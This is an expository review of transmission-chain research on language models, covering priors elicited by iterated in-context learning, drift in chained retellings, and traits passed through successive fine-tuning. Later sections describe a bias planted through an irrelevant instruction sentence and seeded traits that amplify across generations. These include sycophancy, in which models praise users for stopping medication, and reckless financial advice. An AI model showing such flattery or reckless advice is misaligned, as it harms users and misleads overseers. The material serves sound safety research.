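People in a transmission chain have different priors, and a person who takes several turns remembers the earlier ones. Chains of language models can avoid both problems. A model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights (in-context learning), and each new conversation starts from the same weights, with no memory of the last one. If the instructions also stay the same, every learner has the same prior, as the convergence proof requires.

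A developer would create such a chain by pasting one labeler's judgments into the next labeler's prompt as worked examples.

### What GPT-4 expects of everyday quantities

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 several tasks from the human experiments and ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task.

In the chain about men's lifespans, a computer first picks a man's current age at random, up to a starting value of 150. GPT-4 then predicts from that age how long the man will live. If the age is 70, GPT-4 might predict that he will live to 84. The computer then picks a new age between 1 and 84 and gives it to GPT-4 in a fresh prompt. The predicted lifespan is the hypothesis, and the age is the data.

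A man who lives to age L is equally likely to be encountered at any age up to L, so the likelihood of each age is 1/L. Suppose a model's prior is 20% for a lifespan of 60, 50% for 80 and 30% for 90. Encountering the man at 70 rules out a lifespan of 60. Prior times likelihood is 0.5/80 for a lifespan of 80 and 0.3/90 for 90, which gives posteriors of 65% and 35%. Encountering him at 20 rules out nothing and barely changes the prior. The starting value should therefore soon stop mattering, as in the human chains.

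| Quantity | Starting value | Steps to convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Men's lifespans | 150 years | 2 |
| Cake baking times | 120 minutes | 3 |
| Movie running times | 800 minutes | 5 |
| Reigns of pharaohs | 100 years | 8 |
| Length of poems | 200 lines | 10 |
| Movie earnings | $3 billion | 11 |

Movie earnings probably took longest because a few movies earn enormous sums, so a high figure doesn't look absurd. Suppose a model predicts that any movie will end up with 1.5 times its earnings so far. The computer's next figure is on average half the prediction, so the average prediction falls by a quarter at each step. Starting from $3 billion, the average takes ten steps to fall to about $170 million.

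GPT-4's most common answers matched people's for all six quantities. Zhu and Griffiths had to compare the distributions by eye, because the human data were available only as published graphs. The clearest difference was for the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more realistically.

Zhu and Griffiths also checked whether a prior from a chain could predict GPT-4's other judgments. GPT-4 read how often a gene was active in DNA fragments with and without a protein, then estimated the protein's effect. These chains converged in seven steps when the protein could activate the gene and eight when it could suppress it. Zhu and Griffiths then asked GPT-4 about samples of other sizes and compared its answers with those of a Bayesian model. The correlation was 0.86 for activation and 0.79 for suppression with the chain's prior, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 with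 a flat prior. The chain's prior helped only a little, and for suppression its typical error was slightly larger than the flat prior's.

In all these chains the computer generated the data, so GPT-4 only had to learn from them. An AI labeler also has to produce the next learner's data and can introduce errors when it does.

### A coin-flip prior that may not exist

In the coin task, GPT-4 saw how many of ten flips had come up heads and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The computer then used the predicted proportion to generate ten new flips for the next step. The chains started at 30%, 50% or 70% heads, and by the twelfth step most were close to all heads or all tails.

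Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this as a U-shaped prior similar to people's. But it resembled only the human chains in which people chose between two names for an object. When people predicted coin flips, nine out of ten chains moved toward an even split.

Zhu and Griffiths also list the coin chains as converging after one step, although the distribution kept spreading toward the extremes. They tested the gene chains for convergence with a Mann-Whitney test, which mainly detects whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. If they also used it for the coin chains, it would have missed a distribution that spread equally in both directions.

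Cui and Yu asked why a model would expect coins to be completely one-sided, and proposed that it might instead be copying the proportions it saw. With ten flips per step, copying alone would remove about 72% of the variety within chains over 12 steps.

They applied their diagnostic to six models by rerunning the chains from different starting numbers of heads. If a model copies, the share of its chains that end at all heads should equal the starting share of heads.

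| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All heads or all tails | Yes, as copying predicts |
| GPT-4o | Almost always all heads | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mostly all tails | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Spread around an even split | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly few heads | No |

GPT-4o-mini's apparent prior was therefore not a real prior. Cui and Yu did not rerun the original GPT-4, so copying is only a plausible explanation of its result. The two Claude models behaved more like the people who predicted coin flips.

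GPT-4o passed the diagnostic, but Cui and Yu don't think it expects every coin to land heads. It avoided predicting zero heads and may otherwise have copied the proportions it saw. Suppose a model copies every proportion, except that after ten tails it predicts 10 heads in 100. The next ten flips then include at least one head 65% of the time, so the chain can leave all tails. But after ten heads the model predicts 100 in 100, so the chain can never leave all heads, and every chain eventually ends there. Similarly, a labeler that copied rejection rates but never went as low as zero would end up rejecting everything.

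Cui and Yu, like Zhu and Griffiths, set the temperature to 1, so the model picks each token with the probability it assigns to it. This doesn't make the model a sampling learner, because a model that assigns "30" nearly all the probability after three heads in ten flips will answer 30 nearly every time.

In the lifespan task, every model reached much the same distribution from every starting value. A learner that used only the likelihood would predict that each man dies at his current age, because the likelihood of a lifespan L is proportional to 1/L and so is highest for the shortest possible life. No model did that, so they all used some prior. The results don't show that the models were sampling, though Cui and Yu conclude this too. If a model always answered 80 for any man under 70, its chain would also quickly stop depending on the starting value, because the computer picks each new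 age at random. More than four in five of its answers would be 80, and a researcher who assumed sampling would infer a much narrower prior than the model may have.

### Whether the end state is a prior at all

A chain can lose all trace of its starting point even if the model has no consistent prior. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) had models describe something, such as a cat, by repeatedly redrawing one feature given the others. This is Gibbs sampling if all the model's answers fit a single joint distribution, but they may not, because its guesses about coat given breed can conflict with its guesses about breed given coat.

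As long as every answer always has some chance of appearing, the chain still has exactly one end state. If the answers conflict, that state is a compromise, and redrawing the features in a different order can change it. The final policy in a labeling chain could likewise depend on both the model's prior expectations and how the developer arranged the questions.

Researchers can also estimate a prior without a chain. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, work from the probabilities that a model gives to each possible answer. For any two answers, they assume that

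log odds in the model's output = log odds in the prior + evidence in the prompt + noise

Cheng and colleagues tested the method with a cipher that shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The models had to say how large the shift was, but the text was random letters, so the evidence term was zero. Three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families each had their own pattern of preferences among the shifts. The researchers use "prior" to mean a summary of a model's systematic preferences, and they don't assume that models reason by Bayes' rule. A developer could compare such an estimate with the result at the end of a chain to help separate a real preference from a product of copying.

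### A bias planted in the instructions

In the chains above, researchers tried to discover a model's prior. Ren and colleagues instead changed the prior and observed the effect, to test a proposition about learners that share a prior and pass on examples, with an optional selection step in each generation. According to the proposition, after enough generations a learner gives all its probability to one hypothesis, which is a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that pass the selection step.

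In the main experiment, a model saw lists of objects and whether each list turned a light on. For instance, if B alone leaves the light off and A, B and C together turn it on, then A or C must be responsible. The model then wrote a rule that labeled every object "on", "off" or "undetermined", and used the rule to generate examples for the next learner. With five objects and three labels, there are 243 possible rules. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B, which newer models have since surpassed.

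To bias the model, Ren and colleagues renamed the last object "screen" and added "Turn off the screen after the experiment" to the instructions. This sentence was unrelated to the rule, but it made the model more likely to write "screen: off". They used six versions of different strengths. The sentence had more effect when it came before the examples than after them, and less effect when it said "close" instead of "turn off".

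The correct status of the screen was "undetermined". When the examples gave only weak evidence about the rule, the probability of "screen: off" rose to nearly 100% for five of the six versions, and it rose faster when the bias was stronger. Stronger evidence limited this increase. A labeling prompt could contain an equally irrelevant sentence, such as a remark that the company doesn't run a pharmacy, and later labelers might come to treat it as a rule about drug doses.

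These results fit maximizing learners better than sampling learners, which should have settled at a different level for each version. But Ren and colleagues could not measure the prior, because the task needs at least one example. If the stronger versions had already made "screen: off" almost certain before any examples, the chains would only have returned to the prior.

They also report that the model's uncertainty about the whole rule fell almost to zero over the generations. This is weak support for the proposition, since a chain that stuck with a lucky early guess would become just as certain.

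### Why a chain need not settle on one rule

The proof compares a chain of maximizing learners to the EM algorithm. Suppose each learner sees m examples that perfectly represent its predecessor's rule. Switching to a new rule gains ln(P(new) / P(old)) from the prior and loses m × D, where D is the average evidence per example for the old rule over the new one. A maximizing learner switches only if the gain is larger than the loss, so the chain can never move to a rule with a lower prior probability.

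However, it may never move at all. Take the two labeling rules again, with a prior of 0.6 for the lenient rule and 0.4 for the strict one. Half of all labels are about doses and 5% are slips. The gain from switching to the lenient rule is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. For a labeler on the strict rule,

D = 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) × ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 1.32

Even one perfectly representative label would outweigh the prior, so the chain would stay on the strict rule forever.

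Real batches vary by chance, so the chain can switch in both directions and never stays on one rule for good. Ren and colleagues concede in their proof that with one example per generation, the hypotheses form a distribution approximately centered on the best one. Griffiths and Kalish likewise found only a tendency to stay near the peak of the prior. Ren and colleagues argue that the average hypothesis is still the best one, but a strict rule and a lenient rule have no meaningful average.

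A further proposition is meant to show that language models are maximizing learners, which means that a model given examples in its prompt behaves as if it first chose the most probable hypothesis and then generated new examples from it. The proof assumes that the number of examples grows until they identify the predecessor's rule with certainty. Every learner then adopts its predecessor's rule, so the chain amplifies nothing. Ren and colleagues themselves note that very large batches slow a chain down.

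The proposition is best read as predicting the direction in which a chain moves. When the examples leave a question open and the model tends to choose the answer its prior favors most, the chain will usually move toward that answer and may overshoot the prior. How far it moves depends on the number of examples and the model. Ren and colleagues found similar trends when they had different models take turns in a chain and when they fine-tuned a model on rankings of its own responses.

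### What a selection step can and cannot protect

A selection step changes which hypotheses compete. If it removes every hypothesis that fails a test, the learners behave as if their prior were

P′(h) = P(h) / (total prior probability of the hypotheses that pass)

for hypotheses that pass, and zero for the rest.

Suppose a starting model gives 60% probability to accepting every dose reply, 30% to rejecting every one, and 10% to the human readers' rule of rejecting only wrong doses. A developer then discards any labeler that accepts a known wrong dose, which leaves blanket rejection at 75% and the readers' rule at 25%. Sampling learners would settle at those shares, and maximizing learners would probably favor blanket rejection even more. The test would remove the most dangerous rule, but blanket rejection would still be more likely than the readers' rule.

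Ren and colleagues tested selection in the light task. Each chain began with eight examples that fitted two rules, one of which had "screen: off". They treated that rule as the intended one, so the planted bias was helpful in this test. In some chains, the model checked its own rule against the eight examples and revised it. In others, a program checked the rule and gave correct feedback. The table shows how often the last learner's rule explained all eight examples and had "screen: off".

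| Model | No feedback | Feedback from the model itself | Correct feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, older version | 15% | 20% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | 0% | 35% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10% | not available | 30% |

Without feedback, the final rules explained only 4.8 to 6.4 of the original eight examples on average. With the newer GPT-3.5, none of the final rules explained all eight, but 80% still had "screen: off", which reflected the planted bias.

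Correct feedback raised the average to between 6.5 and 7.7. Every check used the original examples, which brought the seed data back into each generation, so the gain didn't come from selection alone. A developer could add the same kind of check by testing every labeler on the human readers' original labels. Self-feedback was less reliable. It helped both versions of GPT-3.5, but Claude 3 Haiku reached the intended rule half as often with it as without. There were only ten target rules, so small differences mean little.

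Ren and colleagues also tested a task with no written rule. A model saw 20 acronyms with the words they stood for and made up 20 more, which became the examples for the next generation. The researchers expected the model to favor acronyms that are also common words. In one version, a filter passed on only acronyms that were not common words.

| Common words at the start | At the end, no filter | At the end, with the filter |
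|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 22% |
| 20% | 94% | 25% |
| 30% | 93% | 45% |
| 40% | 98% | 34% |
| 50% | 96% | 50% |

Ren and colleagues write that the filter brought the share of common words below its starting level, but their figures show this for only one of the five starting points. The filter slowed or stopped the rise, but a model that saw only uncommon acronyms still produced many common ones. The chains without a filter moved clearly toward common words. It is unknown whether they overshot the prior, because nobody measured how many common words the model would have produced without examples.

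This bias may be weaker in larger models. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that language models start with a preference for frequent words and rely on it less as they get more useful information from the context. Larger models tended to rely less on this preference.

A filter also doesn't correct biases it doesn't test for. Ren and colleagues made the acronyms longer or shorter by adding a preference for length, but they warn that other biases can grow unnoticed while a developer filters for one quality.

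Selection can come from use as well as from a filter. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), pairs learned made-up words for 15 pictures and then used them to tell each other which picture to pick. When Llama 3 70B took part, its prompt recorded whether the last exchange about each picture had succeeded. Pairs of models communicated successfully, but their languages were less varied than those of human pairs and reused the same word for different pictures more often. Pairs of one human and one model produced languages closer to the human ones. These pairs kept revising one language instead of teaching it to new learners, so the experiment doesn't show how long a person's influence would last down a chain.

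### Later chains with color words

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, repeated the human experiment on color vocabularies with Google's Gemini 2.0 and three open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B). Each prompt gave six examples of colors for every nonsense word in the vocabulary. The model then named all 330 colors, and a sample of its answers went into the next prompt. Each color appeared only as three numbers, with no indication that they represented a color.

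The first vocabularies were random. Within about four generations, all four models produced vocabularies close to the most informative possible for their complexity. These vocabularies also came to resemble human color vocabularies. Only Gemini 2.0 kept the full range of complexity found in human languages. The other three models ended with simpler vocabularies, which draw fewer distinctions between colors.

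Many chains first became more complex and then slowly simplified. A developer who checked a labeling chain after a few generations might therefore see a detailed, well-organized policy that later labelers would simplify.

Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that the models differed partly in how well they could use many examples at once. With vocabularies of two to six words, every model could repeat at least about 80% of the labels in its prompt. With 14 words and 84 examples, only Gemini could do this, and only sometimes, while most of the models immediately switched to simple vocabularies. Adding examples to the prompt would therefore protect a detailed labeling policy only if the model could use them.

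## Language models retelling text in chains

In the prompt chains above, each model had to infer a rule or a quantity from examples. A model can also pass on a text directly, by rewriting, summarizing or translating what the previous model wrote. Labelers would form such a chain if each wrote up its guidelines for the next.

This differs from learning because the model doesn't have to infer anything. It has the whole text in its prompt and could copy it word for word, whereas a person retelling a story from memory could not. If the text changes anyway, either the instruction required a change or the model tends to make one. The chain's end state therefore shows how a particular model rewrites under a particular instruction, and is a prior only by analogy.

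### Attractors

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They study attractors, values that a property of the text moves toward from many different starting points. An attractor in this sense is the fixed point of a repeated operation, so they don't need to assume that models have priors.

They gave 20 human-written texts to six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3. Each chain had 50 steps and one instruction throughout: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. Software scored every text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property they then fitted a straight line:

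final value = I + s × initial value

The attractor's position is I / (1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. If I is 0.4 and s is 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, the attractor is at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.8. A text that starts at −0.5 would reach 0.3 after 50 steps and 0.46 after another 50.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition, but the test is lenient because it only requires a slope between −1 and 1. Fitting a single line also yields a single attractor even when the chains end in two separate groups, as they did for positivity with both Llama models. The strength of attraction is more informative. It was greatest when models continued a text and least when they rephrased it, so the models' own tendencies had more influence under looser instructions.

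Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to nearly zero. Positivity changed much less when models only rephrased. GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o mini lengthened them.

Testing only one step of a chain could be misleading. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's writing was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic.

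### Stated certainty

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran longer chains with a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each chain had 100 steps, all using the same instruction, "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." They ran 100 chains from each starting text.

One experiment began with ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most cautious called the link "speculative", and the most confident called weight loss "a biological certainty". The texts initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, the cautious texts had become more assertive and the confident ones less so, with nearly all scoring about 4.4.

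Over 100 steps, the average gap between the five more cautious texts and the five more confident ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, or 8% of its original size. This corresponds to an attractor strength of roughly 0.92 by the measure that Perez and colleagues use. The remaining gap was small but statistically clear, so the starting text still had a slight effect.

Ghafouri and Ferrara call the level of certainty on which the chains converged a "default certainty". But all ten texts were about sweeteners, and Gemini may tend to write about that subject with moderate confidence. Chains about a well-established fact or a wild rumor might converge on a different level. If guidelines converged in this way, a firm ban and a tentative suggestion on the same subject could end up sounding equally firm.

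### Exceptions and minority views

The same researchers passed a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries down a chain. Of the 26 details they tracked, about nine survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived. Hedges and quotations had half-lives of one to three steps. The article shrank to about 50 words, and the model mostly deleted details without replacing them.

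Another text set out three views on how organizations should handle personal data. On average, fewer than one of the three was still recognizable at the end of the chain, though this count relied on keywords and may have missed views that the model reworded. The share of texts acknowledging that every option has drawbacks fell from 100% to 59%. The texts tended to shift from presenting the issue as a disagreement between people to presenting it as a framework with several components, but they did not begin to advocate for one side.

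Arguments lost more when they competed with others for space. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in neighborhoods of single-family homes. They classed two as strong and two as weak, based on earlier research into which arguments persuade people. The environmental argument, a weak one, kept 34% of its key terms when it was retold alone and 14% when it was retold with the other three. Across this topic and a second one about campus speakers, strong arguments kept 25% of their key terms when retold with others, and weak ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well.

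A labeling guideline with a main rule and several exceptions has a similar structure. These results suggest that the exceptions would disappear first, especially if the model is told to retell only the important parts.

### Approval and disapproval

The first experiments of this kind suggested that models tend to keep bad news when they retell a story. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, took stories from five earlier experiments with people and had an early version of ChatGPT shorten each one three times in a row. Like people, the model kept more of the details that were negative, threatening, social or consistent with gender stereotypes. For example, it tended to keep the warning about sprained ankles in a report on running shoes and drop the neutral facts.

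The retellings also resolved ambiguity, mostly by making unclear details negative. In one story, a man takes an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. Resolving this is close to what a labeler does when it judges an unclear case. Once a retelling uses the word "stole", the next model receives a story in which the man is a thief. Most of the change came in the first step, so a single summary was enough to introduce the bias.

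*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* reports instead that emotion stayed stable across retellings. It suggests that the methods explain the difference. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which original details survived, while in the later experiment 1,068 people rated whole retellings, including anything the model had added. A model could keep the negative details but balance them with new material.

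In the longer Gemini chains, different kinds of negative judgment fared differently. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five posts about leaving a job, each expressing a different emotion, and had a model classify the results. After the hundredth step, they asked Gemini to rewrite the text once more, this time for a human reader.

| Original emotion | Still classified the same after 100 steps | After the rewrite for a human reader |
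|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

The disgusted post expressed moral condemnation, but after 100 steps, 61% of its descendants were classified as hopeful and 33% as anxious. There was only one post for each emotion, so this result may depend on how the post was worded. Still, the instruction affected the angry post more than the length of the chain did. Its anger survived 100 steps almost intact, and then a single change of audience removed much of it.

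### Languages, temperature and instructions

Retelling sometimes changes a judgment by changing the facts beneath it. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000. After 50, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation.

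Mohamed and colleagues measured such losses by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check how many of the factual statements in each text were supported by the original. For news articles, accuracy fell roughly five times as fast when the chain passed through Thai as when it passed through French, with both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training.

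Mixing models did not reliably help. When translating through Thai, a chain that switched at random between Llama and Mistral lost accuracy more slowly than Mistral alone but faster than Llama alone. In a harder test, where each round trip went through French, Thai, Chinese and German, only about 5% of the statements were still accurate after ten rounds, and 4% after 100. With just French and Thai, the figures were 6% and 4%, so the extra languages sped up the loss but hardly changed the final accuracy.

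Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, also affected accuracy. Mohamed and colleagues tested it with Llama on 30 articles translated through French. At a temperature of almost zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling. A stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any details, also preserved more of the original.

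*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulations of social behavior with language models and argues that many build the result into the prompt. One example is a telephone game by Liu and colleagues (2025), in which 15 GPT-3.5 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". The PIMMUR team reran the game without that phrase, using 20 texts and 100 chains for each version of the prompt, and the messages lost their original meaning significantly faster. The team concluded that the earlier accuracy came from the instruction and was not a natural property of the agents.

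The team also told some agents to be as inaccurate as possible, and found no significant difference in accuracy between these chains and the ones with no instruction about accuracy. But the p-value was 0.079, close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so there may be a real difference that the study didn't detect.

The objection also applies to the Gemini chains. An instruction to share "the important parts" encourages the model to leave things out, and that wording may explain some of the lost hedges and minority views. This is partly good news for developers, because a request for accuracy is easy to add and seems to slow the loss.

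*The PIMMUR Principles* also criticizes Perez and colleagues for using agents with no memory, since people combine what they hear with what they already believe. This is a serious problem for claims about human society, but it matters less here because AI labelers may well have no memory of earlier steps either, and the paper exempts research on how groups of machines themselves behave.

### Chains that settle without meeting

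A chain can stop changing while its text still depends on the starting text. At a temperature near zero, a model rewrites the same text almost identically each time, so once a round trip returns a text unchanged, later rounds will normally do the same. Two different articles can each reach such a point and remain different indefinitely, much like the chains of error-free learners that kept whichever rule they started with.

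Chains can also settle into a cycle. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models asked to paraphrase a text 15 times in a row began alternating among a few versions. Longer passages have more room to vary, and in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini rarely repeated a whole paragraph exactly within 50 steps.

Convergence therefore has to be checked separately for each property. The sweetener texts nearly converged in certainty, but the angry and joyful posts remained clearly negative and clearly positive in tone after 100 steps. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with five posts of increasing emotional intensity, from 2.3 to 6.8 on a seven-point scale. Listed from the least to the most intense starting post, the final scores were 1.1, 1.8, 3.2, 1.5 and 3.7. All five posts became calmer, but their order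 changed. The researchers describe an "emotional thermostat" that pulls texts toward about 2, though that figure is an average over chains that ended far apart.

### What readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people for each topic to read either the original texts or the final versions, which had gone through the whole chain and the final rewrite. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, while readers of the final version answered 42% correctly. Of the second group, 88% knew what share of residents supported the plan, but only 1% could identify the councilman who had voted against it.

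Readers noticed some of the losses. They rated the final library article as less informative and the final emotional posts as less genuine. For a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, their agreement that it presented both sides fairly fell from 6.5 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale.

For certainty, by contrast, readers found the final sweetener texts more credible than the originals, whether the original was cautious or assertive. They also rated the final texts' level of confidence as more appropriate, by about 1.0 point when the original was cautious and 0.8 when it was assertive. No reader saw both versions of a text, so readers couldn't tell how far its confidence had moved. A developer who reviewed only the latest version of a guideline would have the same problem, and could avoid it by comparing that version with the first.

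## Language models trained on their predecessors' outputs

A model that learns from its prompt keeps the same weights throughout a chain. Training changes the weights, so a developer who trains each generation has to choose its starting weights. Every generation in a reinitialized chain has the same prior, while each generation in a continual chain starts from its predecessor's weights, so whatever the predecessor learned becomes part of its prior.

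In the earlier example, readers mark 90% of 1,000 dose replies unacceptable, and the starting model's prior has a mean of 30% and carries as much weight as 100 labels. If the learners are ideal Bayesians, the first learner's expected rate is about 85% in either kind of chain. In a reinitialized chain, that rate falls to 53% after ten generations.

In a continual chain, the second learner starts with a prior that has a mean of 85% and the weight of 1,100 labels. It then sees 1,000 more labels, about 85% of which are "unacceptable", so the expected rate stays at 85% indefinitely. A single chain typically strays from that rate by only about one percentage point, because each new batch is a smaller share of all the labels seen so far.

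So carrying the weights over from one model to the next would preserve most of what the readers said and, on average, would not amplify any of it. In real training, though, new examples can overwrite what a network learned from older ones.

### Planted traits

Do chains of real models behave this way? Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, planted a trait in a model and followed it through successive rounds of training. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They used seven traits:

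- mystical bliss
- a superstitious belief in luck
- hopelessness
- sycophancy, meaning flattery and agreement whatever the user says
- contempt for humanity
- pessimism about the stock of the chipmaker Nvidia
- misalignment, in the form of reckless financial advice

One of the misaligned examples, for instance, tells a user to put an entire work bonus into a single start-up.

Roe and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of one trait. This seed model produced training data for the next model, and so on, with no filtering. At each cycle, GPT-4o-mini rated the new model's answers to 12 test questions for trait strength and coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any cycle from the fourth onward.

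The experiments used three kinds of training. In the first, each model imitated its predecessor's answers to open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas. In the second, each model learned from free-form documents its predecessor had written, to approximate on a small scale pretraining on web pages full of AI text. The third was preference training. The main experiments with answers and documents used reinitialized chains.

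In those experiments, traits mostly held steady or faded toward the starting model's level. Of 270 runs with documents, 12 amplified the trait: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. The amount of data per cycle made a large difference. Bliss and misalignment rose in some runs of Qwen3-32B with 30 documents per cycle, but held steady or decayed with 50. In the experiments with answers, bliss stayed roughly constant when each cycle used 250 or 1,000 examples, and with enough data it lasted for at least 20 cycles.

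Roe and colleagues' results fit the main prediction of the retention formula, n / (n + k), that larger batches preserve more of the starting trait, though they don't test the formula itself. If a trait still had nine-tenths of its strength after 20 cycles, then under the formula the weight of the prior, k, would be about half a percent of the batch size, n, or five examples in a thousand.

That figure is not a reliable measure of the prior, because the number of examples also determines how long a neural network trains. With the batches of two that Roe and colleagues used, the network gets 15 updates per pass through 30 examples and 500 per pass through 1,000. A trait might fade in the smaller runs because training stopped before the model had learned it, even if the examples showed it clearly.

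### Runs that amplified

The formula describes an average, and a single chain built on 30 examples per cycle will vary randomly around it. Some chains would cross a 15-point threshold by luck, especially since crossing it in any cycle from the fourth onward could be enough. The superstition results look like luck, because more evidence for a trait shouldn't make it disappear. A seed model trained on 24 examples led to amplification, but with 26 examples the trait dropped almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

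As a check, Roe and colleagues repeated selected set-ups with new random seeds, which change the order of the training data and the text the models produce. They did this with both the original seed model and a retrained one.

| Trait | Amplified with the original seed model | Amplified with a retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
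| Superstition | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Hopelessness is a clear exception to the explanation by luck, because once a model expressed some hopelessness, its successors usually expressed more. The zero in the last column is only weakly reassuring, since the retrained seed models often barely showed the trait. With 14 examples the seed model barely expressed hopelessness, with 16 its score passed 40, and with 18 it passed 80. A small change in training could therefore leave the chain with nothing to amplify.

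Amplification usually made the text incoherent as well. One superstitious model ended up answering almost entirely in emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies or claims of exhaustion. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural deterrent, since incoherence is hard to overlook. Models amplified for sycophancy, however, stayed fluent while they praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Drift in a labeler might be even harder to notice, because a one-word verdict can change without becoming less coherent.

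### Preference training that compounds

The third kind of training, direct preference optimization, produced amplification much more reliably. Roe and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same question, with the latest model's answer marked as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, as if users always liked the newest model better. In the main version of the experiment, each cycle started from the previous cycle's weights.

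Bliss and superstition rose strongly in these chains, contempt for humanity rose moderately, and misalignment hardly rose at all. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although in some runs the sentences became very short. The trait scores started near the initial model's level, so the planted trait was too weak to show up at first. A developer who tested only the first model or two would probably have found nothing wrong.

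When every cycle started from the initial model instead, the traits mostly stayed the same. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with many pairs per cycle, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

The training objective suggests why the starting point matters so much. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training minimizes

−ln σ(β × [ln(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))])

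Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss falls when the ratio of the model's probability to the reference's rises for the preferred answer compared with the rejected one. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. In both versions, the reference was the model that the cycle started from, so in a continual chain it changed from cycle to cycle.

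A calculation that is not in the paper illustrates the difference between continual and reinitialized chains. Let L be the difference between the latest model and the initial model in the log odds of showing the trait. Because the pairs contrast these two models, suppose one cycle of training shifts the log odds by c × L. A continual chain starts the cycle from the latest model, so the new difference is L + c × L, or (1 + c) × L. A reinitialized chain starts from the initial model, so the new difference is only c × L.

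Take c to be 0.5, and suppose the initial model shows the trait in 5% of its answers and the seed model in 6%:

| Chain | Seed model | After 5 cycles | After 8 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual | 6% | 19% | 88% |
| Reinitialized | 6% | 5% | 5% |

The continual chain grows by half in every cycle, while the reinitialized one loses half. With c close to 1, a reinitialized chain would hold its level, which is roughly what happened when Roe and colleagues trained more aggressively. With c above 1, it would amplify too, so reinitializing prevents amplification only if each round of training is fairly light.

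Carrying weights over from one model to the next was not enough to cause amplification. Roe and colleagues found no clear case of it when they ran a continual chain on documents. Imitation trains a model on what it already does, as in the Bayesian calculation, whereas the preference pairs kept moving it away from the initial model. The pairs had the same effect when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back, so those answers need not come from the initial model.

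### An AI labeler that ranks the answers

In a more realistic version with Llama 2 7B, Ren and colleagues used a separate AI labeler instead of automatically preferring the newest model's answers. In each round, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, the labeler ranked them by helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-ranked answers became the preference pair. The model's weights carried over to the next round.

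The answers grew longer during training. They became much longer than the starting model's answers, and longer than those of a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. GPT-4 also judged them better than the starting model's answers increasingly often.

Ren and colleagues then told the labeler "you are a laconic agent and prefer concise answers". This slowed the growth in length, and the answers remained helpful. A stronger demand for brevity made them much less helpful, presumably because few very short answers could be useful.

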